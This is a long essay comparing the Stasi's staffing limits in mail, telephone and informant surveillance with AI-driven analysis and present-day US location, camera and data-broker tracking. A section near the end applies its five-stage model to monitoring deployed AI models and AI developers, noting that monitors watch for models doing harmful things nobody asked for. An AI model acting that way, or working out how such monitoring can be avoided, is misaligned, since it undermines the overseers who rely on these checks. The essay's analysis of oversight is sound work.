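# The Stasi's Labour Limit, Automated Analysis, and the Monitoring of AI Developers and Models

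## The question and the stages of surveillance

The Ministry for State Security, known as the Stasi, was East Germany's secret police and intelligence service from 1950 to 1990 and answered to the ruling communist party. According to the BStU, the German authority that took charge of its files, Stasi officers opened mail, eavesdropped on critics of the regime, secretly broke into their flats and worked to disrupt opposition groups. They also ran criminal investigations of people they regarded as enemies of the state. By the end of the 1980s the ministry had 91,015 full-time staff and about 189,000 secret informants. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives the same number of informants for 1989, in a country of 16 million people. An earlier estimate was 174,000.

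The Stasi had roughly one staff member or informant for every 57 inhabitants. Its full-time staff alone made up 0.6 percent of the population. The political scientist Minxin Pei told Kuo (2024), in *The Sentinel State*, that the same percentage would give China a secret police of 8.4 million.

Even a service of this size could closely watch only a small fraction of the population. A week has 168 hours, so following one person around the clock takes a little over four officers working 40-hour weeks. If all 91,015 staff had done only this, they could have followed fewer than 22,000 people, about one East German in 740, and none of them would have been free to read the reports.

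Software can now transcribe, translate, summarise and search speech and text without a person listening or reading. This may remove the Stasi's labour limit or only move it to another part of the work, depending on what the work consists of.

### Five stages

Surveillance has five stages. Access means obtaining speech, messages, records or sensor data, for example by steaming open a letter, hiding a microphone in a wall or buying a file of phone locations from a broker. In reading, a person or a machine makes the material usable by listening to a tape, translating it, summarizing it and connecting it with older material. A flag marks an item or a person as deserving a closer look. In review, a person examines the flag and decides whether it is right and what should follow. Action is what the watcher then does, such as making an arrest, imposing a penalty or closing an account.

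The Stasi's work with informants combined these stages. The informant had access by being in the room. The case officer, the full-time officer who met the informant, wrote up the conversation and could judge in the same hour whether it mattered. Automation separates the stages, because a machine can do one while a person still does the next.

A thought experiment shows how the stages of surveillance separate. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) illustrates really intensive surveillance with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones around the neck. The tag provides access by continuously uploading sound and video. Software does the reading and flagging by classifying what the wearer is doing in real time and relaying suspicious feeds to a monitoring station. An officer there watches and listens to the feed and decides what to do. The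 officer can question the wearer over an audio link or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone, and a small fraction of cases end in arrest. Bostrom thinks such a system may soon be affordable, since covering the whole world at about $140 per person per year would take less than one percent of global output. But people still review the feeds and direct the action, working in vast office complexes that are staffed day and night.

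### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the stage whose capacity limits the whole system, so enlarging any other stage changes little. Imagine a police service that records 10,000 phone calls a day. Its listeners can get through 1,000, and they flag one call in 50. Its reviewers can examine 40 flags a day and uphold half. Its field officers can act on 25 cases a day. The service then buys software that analyses every call and flags at the same rate as the listeners.

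| Stage | With human listeners | With machine reading |
|---|---|---|
| Access: calls recorded | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reading: calls read | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Flags raised | 20 | 200 |
| Review: flags examined (at most 40) | 20 | 40 |
| Action: cases acted on (at most 25) | 10 | 20 |

Before the purchase, the listeners were the bottleneck. More reviewers would have sat idle, and more microphones would only have added to the unheard tapes. After the purchase, the service reads ten times as much but acts only twice as often, because the reviewers are now the bottleneck and 160 flags a day go unexamined. If the service hires enough reviewers to handle 50 flags a day, the field officers reach their limit of 25 cases, and adding more reviewers has no further effect.

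The same thing in symbols: let N be the calls recorded, L the number that listeners or machines can read, f the share flagged, R the number of flags that reviewers can examine, u the share they uphold, and A the number of cases that field officers can handle. Then

actions per day = min(A, u × min(R, f × min(N, L))).

Raising L helps only until f × L exceeds R. However, software may also rank its flags. If half of the 200 flags would survive review, a perfect ranking would give the reviewers 40 good ones each day, and the field officers would be fully occupied without any new reviewers. Better reading can therefore make up for some of the missing review, but only to the extent that the ranking is accurate.

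### The argument that the limit is gone

The claim that AI ends the Stasi's difficulty rests on three premises:

1. People's time limited the Stasi's reach.
2. Machines now do that work cheaply.
3. Nothing else limits reach to a similar degree.

If all three hold, the limit is gone. Writers on the subject spend most of their effort on the first two.

In *AI and Spying*, a law-journal essay that grew out of *AI and Mass Spying* (Schneier, 2023), the security technologist Bruce Schneier distinguishes surveillance, in the narrow sense of tracking people, from spying, which means listening to them. A private detective hired for surveillance reports where the target went, what they bought and whom they met, while one hired to spy reports what the target said. Phones, payment cards and email providers automated the tracking long ago. Listening still took a person, because even with a tap on the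 line or spyware on the phone, somebody had to sit through the conversations and make sense of them. Keyword filters of the kind that Chinese censors use were coarse and easy to get around. "Mass spying has always been limited by the need for human labor," Schneier writes, and he argues that AI is about to change that. A language model can reduce an hour-long meeting to a page, or sort millions of conversations by topic.

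Schneier acknowledges that the software misses things and makes mistakes, but he argues that human listeners do too, and that the software improves every year and can run in as many copies as the watcher wants. He also argues that a watcher with stored recordings no longer has to choose its targets before it starts to listen. It can search the recordings later to find out, for example, who has talked about a given topic in the last month, or whether somebody told person A to do what A did.

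The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a broader claim that also covers access. In *The world after coronavirus*, Harari (2020) wrote that fifty years earlier the KGB, the Soviet secret police, could neither assign an agent to follow each of 240 million citizens nor process all the information its agents gathered. He discussed the two shortages separately that June in a conversation with Taiwan's digital minister Audrey Tang, reprinted in *Viral Alarm* (Barmé, 2020). There were never enough agents to follow everybody all day, and even if there had been, somebody else would have had to read and analyse their paper reports. Sensors, cameras and microphones now replace the agents, and machine learning replaces the analysts. Harari calls the result possible but not inevitable, since politics decides how a country uses its technology.

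Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, extends the argument to enforcement. In an interview with Ezra Klein of The New York Times, excerpted in New Savanna's *Government surveillance and AI (the Pentagon vs. Anthropic)* (2026), Ball says that the US government can already obtain most of the data people produce but lacks the staff to analyse it. Ball argues that AI provides an "infinitely scalable work force", which would let the state enforce every law to the letter. Ball recalls an intelligence agency saying that it would need eight million analysts to process a year's data. The figure probably comes from *GEOINT 2017 Symposium* (2017), a speech from the NGA, the US agency that interprets satellite images. The speech made the narrower claim that eight million people would be needed to process by hand the commercial imagery the agency expected over twenty years. The figure still gives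 an idea of how much more data was being collected than analysts could read.

Each of these arguments covers only some of the five stages. Schneier's covers reading and flagging, and Harari's covers access and reading. Ball's conclusion is about action, but his scalable workforce takes over the work of analysis. Getting from analysis to enforcement requires the third premise, that no other shortage becomes the limit once machines do the reading.

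*The Adolescence of Technology*, by Dario Amodei, gives an argument for that premise. Amodei heads Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. The limit he describes has little to do with reading. Autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse to go beyond a certain point. Armed drones controlled by AI would not have this limit. Amodei imagines swarms of them following every citizen, in which case machines would also do the work of the action stage. He presents this as a danger of much more powerful AI and says that drone warfare is not yet fully autonomous.

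### The case that people remain the limit

One objection to this is that a machine can read everything, but its findings have no effect until people have judged them true and acted on them. If the number of findings grows with the amount of reading, more people are needed to do this, and the watcher is short of staff again at a later stage.

Schneier himself once made half of this case, about a plan to find terrorists by searching the records of the whole US population. In *Data Mining for Terrorists* (2006), he calculated that if a detector sifted a trillion events a year and wrongly flagged one innocent event in a hundred, the police would have 27 million false leads to investigate every day. The two positions are compatible because the amount of review needed depends a good deal on what the search is for. Terrorist plots are extremely rare and follow no fixed pattern, while people who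 pass on a rumour or plan to go to a protest are far more numerous and often say so in plain words.

The other half of the objection concerns action. China is the natural test because it has both advanced surveillance technology and the will to use it. Minxin Pei, who pieced together a picture of the system from local government yearbooks, concludes that it relies mainly on labour and organisation. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), Pei describes local officials and informants checking in person on the whereabouts of people on the authorities' lists, and teams of five watching a single important target around politically sensitive dates. Pei roughly estimates that the most common kind of informant makes up 0.7 to 1.1 percent of the population, while the Stasi's informants made up about 1.2 percent of East Germany's. Between 7.3 and 12.7 million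 people are on the two main watch lists, and Pei expects that the system could be overwhelmed if another one percent of the population turned to protest. These findings predate the current generation of AI models, and Pei concedes that outsiders know little about how the technical side works, but they suggest that cameras and databases, at least, had not replaced in-person checks.

Defenders of the original argument can reply that a watcher saves labour by reviewing badly. US intelligence agencies may keep certain intercepted material about Americans beyond five years only if a senior official finds in writing that it serves an authorised purpose. A language model could draft these justifications faster than any workforce, and their number may make the official's signature a weaker check, as Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026) warns. A government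 willing to punish innocent people could act on flags without any review. A watcher can also save labour on action, because people who know that somebody is listening conform and censor themselves, as Schneier notes. A state may therefore control many more people than it arrests.

The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how many flags a given search produces, how much the watcher cares about being right, and how far machines or fear alone can take the place of human action. The first can be calculated. The other two depend on who is watching, and differ greatly between a court that must convict on evidence and a secret police that wants people to keep quiet.

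### When the watched party is a company or a machine

The same chain of work appears in two present-day tasks unrelated to secret police. One is monitoring AI models that are in use by customers or inside the company that made them. The watcher, usually that company, wants to catch customers who misuse the model and cases where the model does something harmful that nobody asked for. It has access to what passes through its servers. Software reads the conversations and the record of the model's actions and raises flags, staff review some of the flags, and the company may then close an account or withdraw the model.

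Schneier's point about listening applies here almost unchanged. By Amodei's account, some AI companies are in daily contact with tens or hundreds of millions of users, and no staff could read all those conversations. Monitoring a model this way is also ordinary surveillance of its users, since anyone who reads what a model was asked reads what a person wrote. It doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the maker never sees the conversations.

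The other task is monitoring AI developers, the organisations that train advanced models. A government, an auditor or some other outsider tries to establish what a company is training, how it tests its models and whether it keeps its commitments. Amodei, who runs such a company, writes that AI companies "should be carefully watched", because ordinary corporate governance, which exists to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, is unlikely to be enough. Bostrom had earlier proposed monitoring scientists in biotechnology laboratories more closely, as a limited measure in a field where a dangerous discovery seemed especially likely.

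Monitoring AI developers takes a different proportion of labour at each stage. There are few developers, so a watcher could assign a whole team to each one, which the Stasi could do for only a small fraction of the population. But each developer produces so many messages, test results and lines of code that outsiders could hardly read them without machines. Action might mean halting a training run that has cost a fortune, and no official will order that because of a flag nobody has examined. A company can also keep its records on its own premises and employ lawyers to keep outsiders away from them, so the labour shortage may begin at the access stage.

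## How the Stasi used its people, and where they ran short

The argument that AI removes the Stasi's limit assumes that people's time restricted what the Stasi could watch. There is enough evidence to check this, since the ministry kept statistics on its own work and much of its paperwork survives. Information from informants, letters and telephone calls reached the files by different routes, and each route ran short of people at a different point.

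Not all of the 91,015 full-time staff did surveillance. The soldiers of the ministry's guard regiment, for example, did no intelligence work, according to Münkel's *Staatssicherheit* (2015), a reader from the Stasi archive. In the Stasi-Unterlagen-Archiv's *Anatomie der Staatssicherheit*, the historian Jens Gieseke writes that the ministry's strict personnel rules applied to everyone from the kitchen help to the minister. The rules demanded complete devotion to the party and restricted whom staff could have contact with. In the 1980s fewer young people were willing to live like that, even in circles close to the party, so the ministry could not easily fix a shortage by hiring.

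### Recruiting and running an informant

In June 1953 workers across East Germany rose against the government, and the Stasi had given the party no warning. It spent the next three decades enlarging its network of informants to prevent another uprising. In his chapter of Münkel's reader, the historian Bernd Florath explains that people hide what they think where the state punishes dissent, so the state knows no more about their opinions than anyone else does. The Stasi therefore needed informants at pub tables and family parties. It put little trust in people who volunteered to denounce a neighbour, because it could not be sure of their motives. It preferred informants it had chosen and instructed itself, and whose reports it could check.

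Choosing informants took a lot of work. Before an officer approached a candidate, the Stasi investigated their character, interests and friends, using the same methods it used on suspects. The officer then had to find a motive to appeal to, such as political conviction, hope of a better career, a past offence to make up for, or anger at the bureaucracy. A skilful officer could persuade an angry candidate that secret reports would help to fix the bureaucracy. Direct blackmail was rare because it produced unreliable informants. A successful recruitment normally ended with a handwritten pledge, in which the informant also chose a cover name.

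From then on, the case officer and informant met regularly, mostly in flats the Stasi kept for this purpose. The informant reported orally or in writing, and the officer wrote up the meeting for the file. The officer also had to keep informants willing, by talking them out of their scruples and leaving the consequences of quitting unclear. Many informants still quit in the 1980s. Some told a friend or a pastor what they were doing, which made them useless as agents and wasted the work of recruiting them.

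Florath also describes a problem that more officers would not have solved. The Stasi found that convinced supporters of the regime made the most reliable informants, but the regime's critics did not confide in such people. About half of all informants belonged to the ruling party, compared with 18.5 percent of adults. Only 17 percent of informants were women, and young people and pensioners were also under-represented. Such a network covered offices and factories better than private life.

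### How many informants, and how many to an officer

The estimate of about 189,000 informants in 1989 comes from Helmut Müller-Enbergs, the main authority on the subject. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the archive's online collection of documents, 173,000 of them worked for the domestic units, and the foreign intelligence branch ran another 13,400 in East Germany and 1,550 in West Germany. The rest worked for other units. The earlier estimate of 174,000 is almost the same as the domestic figure, and the gap of 15,000 between the two totals is almost exactly the number that foreign intelligence ran. The two estimates therefore probably agree on how many people spied on their neighbours and colleagues, and differ in whether they include the foreign intelligence branch's informants.

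The domestic informants had very different jobs. The approximate numbers below are Florath's.

| Category, with the Stasi's abbreviation | Number | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary informants (IMS) | 90,000 | Report on their own workplace or area of duty |
| Experts (IME) | 7,000 | Give specialist opinions, carry out special tasks |
| Lead informants (FIM) | 4,500 | Instruct other informants |
| Informants in contact with supposed enemies (IMB) | 4,000 | Join opposition circles, report on them and disrupt them |
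| Providers of cover (IMK) | 30,000 | Lend a flat, telephone or letterbox |
| Openly loyal helpers (GMS) | 33,000 | Support the Stasi in firms and public offices |

The first four categories add up to about 106,000 people, but only about 4,000 of them did the job that most people associate with Stasi informants. The 30,000 registered providers of cover mainly helped the others meet their officers unseen.

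The number of informants per officer depends on which of these categories are counted. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, Main Department XX, which dealt with the churches, the arts and the political opposition, had 461 staff in the autumn of 1989, and just over 200 of them ran slightly more than 1,500 informants, or seven to eight each. The number of case officers in the whole ministry is less certain. If it was between 12,000 and 13,000, each had 13 or 14 domestic informants on paper, or eight or nine without the providers of cover and the openly loyal helpers. The lower figure is close to the ratio in Main Department XX, which makes the estimate of case officers plausible.

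Eight or nine informants could take up most of an officer's time. Suppose that an officer met each of them every two weeks, and that preparing for a meeting, getting there unobserved, holding it and writing it up took most of a working day. Eight informants would then fill about 17 of the 21 or so working days in a month, leaving four for investigating new candidates and everything else. An officer with 14 active informants could not have kept up. The lead informants took over some of the meetings, but the Stasi had only 4,500 of them. Adding informants without adding officers would therefore have meant fewer meetings with each one or thinner reports.

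### Whether the figure of 189,000 is too high

In *Stasi konkret* (2013), the historian Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk objected to the domestic total of 173,000. He pointed out that the yearly overviews for Erich Mielke, the minister for state security, counted only the first four categories in the table, and asked whether historians should do the same. Full-time officers or existing informants had often rented the secret flats themselves, so those entries in the register did not represent additional informants. Kowalczuk argued that the openly loyal helpers often dealt with the Stasi much as any official did. Leaving out both categories would reduce the total to between 106,000 and 110,000.

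According to BStU's *Bericht über die Erhebungen zur Problematik der IMK und GMS* (2014), the archive's researchers tested the objection by pulling 872 files on secret flats and similar arrangements that were active at the end of 1988. They could evaluate only 502, because the rest were missing, damaged or badly kept. No informant was behind the entry in 245 of the 502, or 49 percent. The other 257 concerned civilians who had pledged themselves to the Stasi. Of those, 71 had also delivered reports, and 33 of the 71 had given information about particular people.

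This seems to support Kowalczuk, but the sample was probably skewed. The Stasi's statistics for December 1988 list 25,730 secret flats and houses with an informant and 6,503 without, a ratio of about four to one. After 1983 clerks moved entries without an informant into a separate category, and a check of 182 index cards found only four mistakes. The more likely explanation is that officers destroyed files in the autumn of 1989, starting with those that would expose real people.

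The archive examined all 144 surviving files on openly loyal helpers from the district office in Nordhausen. Thirteen contained no reports, and 51 people had reported only on work matters. Another 43 had also reported on people or events from their free time, which their jobs did not require. About a third had signed a pledge, and many had not even promised to keep the relationship secret.

BStU kept the figure of 189,000 because both categories included many people who did work for the Stasi in secret, and nobody could reliably subtract the others. Its report also warns that the Stasi's clerks counted files, and that many files in every category had lain untouched in an officer's steel cabinet for long periods. The number of informants actually reporting in a given month was therefore lower than any of the totals, by an unknown amount. The 189,000 files show how many sources the Stasi had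 signed up, which was more than its officers could keep busy.

### Letters

In principle, all mail in East Germany went past the Stasi. Department M, its postal department, had rooms in all 15 of the country's letter-sorting offices that postal workers could not enter. The officers there wore postal uniforms and called themselves Department 12 of the post office. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, Department M had 2,192 officers in October 1989, 516 in Berlin and 1,676 in the districts.

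The officers first sorted letters by the outside of the envelope. They compared names and addresses with those on large search boards and looked for particular handwriting and other suspicious features. They took a closer look at all international mail, at letters to or from East Berlin and the district capitals, and at letters from postboxes along the transit roads. Couriers carried the selected letters to a Stasi building, where staff loosened the glue with steam, read the contents, copied or microfilmed what seemed important, and resealed the envelope. They confiscated some letters. Between 1984 and 1989, they also took about 32 million West German marks from the mail for the state budget.

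The officers recorded who was writing to whom. A card index listed these connections alphabetically by name, with details from the police register of residents. This was an early form of what we now call metadata. An envelope could show that two people knew each other even when nobody had opened the letter.

The process normally had to finish within twelve hours so that the post office could deliver the letter without a noticeable delay. People noticed delays and took them as a sign that somebody was reading their mail. Unlike a file, a letter could not wait for a reader. If no reader was free in those hours, the letter was sent on unread, and the Stasi lost its contents unless somebody had copied it.

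According to an internal Stasi thesis that Arno Polzin discusses in his chapter of Münkel's reader, one sorter in the 1970s handled 4,000 to 6,000 items per shift, and one reader got through about 800 letters a day. In an eight-hour shift, that allows five to seven seconds per envelope and 36 seconds per letter. Polzin doubts the figure for readers. He finds it hard to imagine that anybody kept up that rate day after day, because the letters varied in length and handwriting and readers had to check them against a growing list of criteria.

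From the 1970s on, the department acquired machines to open and close envelopes, and X-ray equipment to look inside packages. In the 1980s the machines in Leipzig could process up to 1,000 letters per shift, and the bottleneck became reading letters rather than opening them. Polzin argues that the Leipzig figure can't be multiplied by 15 to get a total for the whole country, because the Stasi didn't have the staff to operate the machines and read the letters.

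The department's staff grew too, by 41.5 percent between 1979 and 1983, while the machines were coming into use. This does not prove that the machines created the extra work, because contacts between East and West Germans had multiplied since the treaties of the early 1970s and the whole ministry expanded in response. But the machines clearly did not let the department manage with fewer people.

### Telephone calls

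Department 26, which tapped telephones inside East Germany, had about 1,000 staff in 1989, most of them technicians. Over 400 worked in Berlin and some 600 in the districts. Angela Schmole's *Abhören, Beobachten, Verwanzen und Markieren* (2006) traces the department's development. Main Department III eventually became responsible for tapping calls to the West, and it also intercepted radio traffic in West Germany. It had over 2,300 staff in Berlin and 600 more in the districts.

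Department 26 tapped a telephone only when another part of the ministry named a person or number. Its technicians connected the line, often with the help of informants who worked for the post office. By contrast, officers could inspect letters without having anybody in mind.

Bugging a room took more effort. On 1 April 1983 five officers went to a private flat in Oderberger Straße in East Berlin to prepare it for bugging. Two of them later reported that their colleagues from Department 26 had left with a video game, a calendar, some circuit boards and probably a set of bathroom scales and a cassette recorder. In the first nine months of 1989, the Leipzig branch made 137 such installations in homes and business premises, including hidden cameras, and prepared 88 hotel rooms. It intercepted about a quarter of a million telephone calls in the same period. Tapping a telephone took far less labour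 than bugging a room, but it picked up only what people were willing to say on the telephone.

In the early 1960s, Stasi staff listened to telephone calls on headphones and took notes by hand. By the middle of the decade they were testing recorders that started automatically when someone lifted the receiver. About twenty years later, in 1986, the Stasi introduced a uniform system called CEKO. One CEKO unit could monitor up to five telephones at once, identify the numbers and record for 120 minutes unattended. The district capitals all had the system by 1988, but the smaller county offices were still waiting for it when the Berlin Wall fell.

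Accounts of the Stasi's wiretapping capacity differ. Schmole writes that by the end of the 1980s it could tap almost 20,000 lines at the same time in East Berlin alone, whereas Polzin gives a maximum of 4,000 calls at once. Schmole may be counting connected lines and Polzin calls in progress, since most tapped lines would be silent at any given moment. Neither figure measures how many calls anyone listened to.

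There is a detailed account of one day, 28 October 1978, when a section of Department 26 monitored 14 lines between West and East Berlin and recorded 783 calls. From these it extracted 33 items that it judged significant, roughly one for every 24 calls, and 92 reports on people's moods and opinions. It found one plan to escape to the West, four applications to emigrate and eight contacts that seemed worth following up. The staff typed 189 transcripts, about one for every four calls.

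The figures for 1989 are much larger. In both districts the number of transcripts was small next to the number of calls.

| District, January to September 1989 | Calls intercepted | Transcripts | Transcripts as a share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leipzig | 248,325 | 14,945 | 6.0% |
| Karl-Marx-Stadt | 444,000 | 10,266 | 2.3% |

Leipzig was intercepting about 910 calls a day, up from 490 in 1985, before the new system. Automatic recording was probably one reason for the increase. The Rostock branch reported only 6,030 calls for the same nine months, so the figures from Leipzig and Karl-Marx-Stadt do not represent the whole country.

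### What the unread calls show

The Stasi's staff may have transcribed few calls because most contained nothing of interest, so these figures alone do not show that it was recording far more than it had the people to read. On the day in 1978, only 4 percent of calls yielded something significant. If that day was typical, a service with unlimited staff might also have transcribed only a few percent of calls.

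The 1978 figures are inconclusive because they come from an unusual day. It was a Saturday, and the head of the department reported the work as a special "work deployment". The lines ran between East and West Berlin, and the Stasi expected to hear about escape plans on them. The staff may have produced one transcript for every four calls because they had more time to type, or only because they had chosen lines that carried more useful calls.

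Comparing the two districts gives somewhat clearer evidence of a shortage. Karl-Marx-Stadt intercepted 79 percent more calls than Leipzig but produced 31 percent fewer transcripts. If staff had typed up everything relevant, more calls would probably have led to more transcripts. The number of typists may have limited the number of transcripts, but Karl-Marx-Stadt may also have tapped less interesting people or had stricter rules about what was worth typing.

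If a call lasted three minutes on average, Leipzig's 910 calls came to about 45 hours of tape a day, which eight full-time listeners could have heard once. If typing up an hour of speech takes five hours, transcribing all of it would have required 40 more people. The 600 district staff worked in 14 branches, since headquarters covered Berlin, so an average branch had 43 people, most of them technicians. On these assumptions, a branch could perhaps have listened to everything once, but not transcribed it all. In practice the shortage was worse, because listeners often had to replay a tape several times to separate useful information from family gossip.

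The best evidence comes from Polzin, who states in Münkel's reader that by the end of the 1980s the Stasi had nowhere near enough staff to look after the listening equipment and, above all, to evaluate and analyse the recordings. This supports the first premise, but the transcripts alone do not show how much the Stasi missed. If the yield of 1978 was at all typical, the Stasi would have learned nothing from the great majority of the unread calls.

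The Stasi also could not make up for the shortage by listening to recordings later, because tape was scarce and the staff erased and reused it after a very short time. If someone came under suspicion in June, the recording of a call that had seemed unimportant in March was already gone. Cheap storage alone would have removed this part of the problem, even without machines that could understand speech.

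### The Stasi's computers

The ministry hoped early on that machines would do some of the reading. In 1969 Mielke issued an order on electronic data processing, and Department 26 began to test programs meant eventually to sift telephone traffic for useful material. The same year, the central evaluation group took charge of the ministry's computing and of the computer centre being set up. Schmole describes slow progress after that. Computer-aided listening posts took years to develop, hard currency for Western equipment ran short in the 1980s, and parts of the public telephone network dated from the 1920s.

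The machines took over mostly clerical work. They started and stopped the recorders, stored the number and time of each call, and supplied the name and address for each number. Staff then filed the people in a card index ordered by telephone number. According to the Stasi-Mediathek, the central evaluation group had a separate section to maintain and develop the "manual" parts of its information system, which suggests that cards and paper remained important alongside the computers.

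Two projects came closer to the content of messages. Department 26 kept a bank of about 2,000 voices of people in the opposition, which it used to identify unknown speakers. Staff classified each voice by features such as dialect and tone, and tried to infer the speaker's age and education. The mail department worked on handwriting. The German Federal Archives' catalogue entry *Kopien von Briefen aus der Postkontrolle und Klassifizierungsalgorithmen zur lateinischen Schreibschrift* lists a file with copies of letters and rules for classifying the script in them. It is unclear from the entry whether a computer ever applied the rules. Both projects were about who had spoken or written, and staff still had to listen or read to find out what a person meant.

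### From material to cases

Officers used the material to open and pursue two main kinds of case against particular people. The milder kind was an "operational person check" (OPK). According to *The Stasi Files Unveiled*, its purpose was to confirm or dismiss a suspicion, to identify people hostile to the state, or to vet somebody in a position of power. An OPK could lead to an "operational case" (OV), a more intensive investigation in which informants approached the target or exploited existing contacts. An OV might also involve covert harassment.

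The yearly overviews for Mielke counted both kinds of case next to the informants, so the leadership evidently saw them as a measure of the ministry's work. Better interception would not have been enough, because each OV also required informants with access to one particular person, and a case officer to instruct them and compare their reports with the letters and transcripts. Few cases went to trial. According to Roger Engelmann's chapter in Münkel's reader, 2,572 people stood trial after a Stasi investigation in 1988, fewer than one for every 35 full-time staff. That figure understates the ministry's reach, because by then it tried to avoid arresting well-known opponents to protect East Germany's reputation abroad.

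Even if software had done all the work of Department M, Department 26 and Main Department III, it would have replaced only about 6,100 people, or one in fifteen of the ministry's full-time staff. It would have helped mainly by analysing the letters and calls that nobody had time for. Much of life in East Germany also never passed through a telephone line. At the end of the 1980s, the post office had 1.3 million unfilled applications for a telephone, and applicants waited ten years or more.

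## Getting at private life without informants

The Stasi relied mainly on informants to learn what East Germans said away from a telephone, because bugging a flat took so much labour. Most adults now buy and carry a smartphone, which has a microphone, cameras and a location receiver. A state that can use those devices may need fewer informants, though informants did more than pass on information.

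### What an informant supplied

Informants got into private rooms because people invited them. Friends told them things they would never have put in a letter, and if an answer was vague, the informant could ask again. Informants also knew the people they reported on. An informant who had worked beside a colleague for ten years could tell whether a remark about "getting out of here" meant leaving the country, the firm or a marriage. The few who joined opposition circles could also influence what a group did, for instance by starting quarrels or talking members out of a plan.

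Devices replace an informant's presence much better than they replace the other things an informant does. A phone is in the room as often as any friend, and could in principle record everything people say there. But it cannot ask questions, and nobody confides in it, unless the owner is talking to a chatbot whose maker keeps the conversations. A long record of someone's messages, purchases and movements supplies some of the context that an old acquaintance would have. A program can win trust or steer a group only by taking part in the conversation.

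### Who holds the data

Companies hold most of the data that could stand in for an informant's presence. A government can demand it, buy it or break into a device to get it. The usual routes in the United States are these:

| Source | Who holds the data | How an agency gets it | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone location | Phone networks, software makers, app companies | Warrant or purchase | Where a phone was, and which phones were near it |
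| Commercial data | Advertising companies and data brokers | Purchase | Movements, interests, spending |
| Licence-plate cameras | Police forces and camera companies | Search of a shared database | Where a car was at certain moments |
| Face recognition | Government photo databases, private companies | Its own system or a subscription | Who is in a picture |
| Microphones in devices | The device's maker, if it stores recordings | Warrant, or spyware | What people said while the device recorded |
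| Seized or hacked phone | The phone's owner | Seizure and copying software, or spyware | Messages, photographs, contacts |

### Phone location and purchased data

Phone location data is the closest substitute for a team of officers following somebody. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the US Supreme Court ruled that police conduct a Fourth Amendment search, which generally requires a warrant, when they obtain days or months of a suspect's location records from a phone network. On 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States*, it applied the same principle to a few hours of location data from a technology company, as the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) explains. The case concerned a "geofence", a request for all the phones that were in a given area at a given time, which police can make without having a suspect.

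Agencies can also buy location data. When an app shows an advertisement, it often sends the phone's advertising ID and position to an auction where many companies bid for the space, and any of them may keep the data. Brokers collect and resell it. According to an internal government document described by Cox (2026) in *CBP Tapped Into the Online Advertising Ecosystem To Track Peoples’ Movements*, the US border agency, CBP, used such data to track people's precise movements over time. The data often comes from games, dating services and fitness trackers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought similar tools, which can monitor the phones in an entire neighbourhood.

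In March 2026 the FBI's director testified under oath that the bureau also buys commercially available data, as FedScoop (2026) reported. According to The Washington Times (2026), this reversed what the previous director had told Congress in 2023. Senator Ron Wyden called the purchases a violation of the Fourth Amendment, while Senator Tom Cotton defended them. In The Intercept's *The AI Doomsday Future Is Not Inevitable* (2026), the journalist Jason Koebler calls the use of surveillance contractors "a way to sidestep warrant requirements". *Chatrie* did not settle the matter, because the police in that case had demanded the data from Google rather than bought it.

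It is hard to tell how much data the government buys. US intelligence agencies published their first report on their purchases in September 2026. Sherman (2026), in *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?*, argues that Congress should require the same of federal law enforcement. Buying in bulk also leaves the government with the Stasi's problem of having more material than anyone can read. Patel (2026), in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, warns that the Pentagon could use its access to commercial language models to surveil Americans.

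An agency can buy a subscription to location data and follow a person's movements, which would have taken the Stasi more than four officers per person. It can also trace where someone went over the previous month, which no Stasi team could do after the fact. But location data contains no speech. If six phones spend an evening in the same flat, the data shows that there was a gathering and perhaps the names of the six owners. An informant at the table would also have known whether they were planning a strike or watching football.

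### Cameras on roads and streets

Flock Safety sells cameras that read the number plates of passing cars, and police can search the results in a national database. In May 2026 a sheriff's deputy in Tulsa County, Oklahoma, saw a car with California plates change lanes without signalling. The deputy looked up the car and found about 50 sightings in several states over the past month, then stopped the driver, asked about the journeys, searched the car and found a large quantity of methamphetamine. Smalley (2026) reports in *Oklahoma judge’s Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court’s digital evidence* that a federal judge, Sara Hill, threw out the evidence on 1 October because the deputy had no warrant. Hill relied heavily on *Chatrie*. Most earlier courts had allowed such database searches, and the ruling does not bind other judges.

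In November a federal judge in Alabama, Bill Lewis, disagreed with Hill. According to *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026), Lewis reasoned that the cameras provide only a snapshot of a car on a public road and that courts should not speculate about what Flock may be able to do later. Fifty sightings in a month is about one every 14 hours, much less than can be learned from a phone. Even so, the deputy, working alone, learned from a database search what would once have required a team of officers to tail the car for a month.

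The cameras also let a local police force search far beyond its own area. In May 2025 Texas officers searched 83,000 cameras across the country, including some in states where abortion is legal, for a woman who they said had self-administered an abortion. The sheriff said that her family feared she would bleed to death and that the officers wanted to get her to a hospital. TechSpot's *Federal judge calls Flock search unconstitutional* reports that a bill in Congress would ban plate readers.

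Face recognition can identify people on foot if a database already links their face to a name. In July, Cushing (2026) described a leaked list of the tools available throughout ICE, which included phone location data and face-recognition apps. Agencies can also combine these sources. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein, 2026) describes an app that the data-analysis company Palantir made for ICE. The app shows possible deportation targets on a map, with a dossier on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. Epstein, who works for the ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil-liberties group, concludes that automated monitoring has freed the government from the limit that its staff numbers used to set. This is nearly true of finding people, but ICE still needs officers to send to the addresses it finds.

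### Microphones and seized phones

Speech is harder to obtain. A smart speaker normally sends sound to its maker only after it detects its wake word, so the maker mostly holds recordings of requests for music and the weather. Companies may also resist handing recordings over. When Arkansas police investigating a death wanted recordings from an Amazon Echo, Amazon objected until the defendant agreed to their release in 2017. To hear the rest of a household's conversation, a state would have to break into the device or make the maker change its software.

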